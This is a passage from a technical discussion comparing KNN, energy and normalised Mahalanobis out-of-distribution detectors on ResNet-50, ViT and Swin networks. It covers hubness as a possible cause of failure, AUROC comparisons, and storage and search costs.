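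Those measurements didn't involve OOD detection, and Yang, Kim and Bahk didn't measure hubness in their own networks. Their results also fit the hubness explanation poorly. Hubness tends to increase with the number of dimensions, but the worst failure was on the ViT, which has 768 features, compared with 2,048 for the ResNet-50. KNN also works much better with the full reference set than with small samples, although both use the same feature space. Hubness is therefore a possible cause, but there is little evidence for it in this case. A direct test would count how often each stored image appears among the neighbours of OOD inputs, remove the most frequent ones and compute the AUROC again.

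### KNN and energy with every image stored

With the full reference set, which allows a fairer comparison, KNN averages 81.1% over the three ImageNet networks and energy averages 81.8%. Energy is ahead by 2.5 points on the ResNet-50 and 1.5 on the ViT, while KNN is ahead by 1.9 on the Swin network. KNN varies by 8 points between networks and energy by 5. Three networks are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences, but these results don't support the idea that KNN is more stable across networks.

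Even with 1% of the images, the normalised Mahalanobis distance beats KNN with the full set on all three networks. Using the full set raises its average by only one point. The distance relies on means and a covariance, which combine information from many examples, so it depends less than KNN on which images are stored. It looks like a safer choice than KNN for an image classifier with little room for stored data.

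### Storage and search

Yang, Kim and Bahk report that the normalised Mahalanobis distance needs 32 megabytes of storage on a ResNet-50, less than a third of what KNN needs even when it uses only 1% of the images.

The search takes little time. Sun and colleagues found that searching the full set added about 3.3 milliseconds per image, or just under an hour of computing for a million images, while searching 1% of it added no measurable time. Changing *k* hardly affects the search time as long as *k* stays below about 1,000.

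Maintenance may be more of a burden. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that KNN needs more storage as the reference data grows, and that updating the data usually means maintaining a search index. For most text classifiers, though, storage is a weak reason to avoid KNN or to keep only a sample of the reference data. RoBERTa-base produces 768 features per text, so 50,000 training texts take up only about 150 megabytes.
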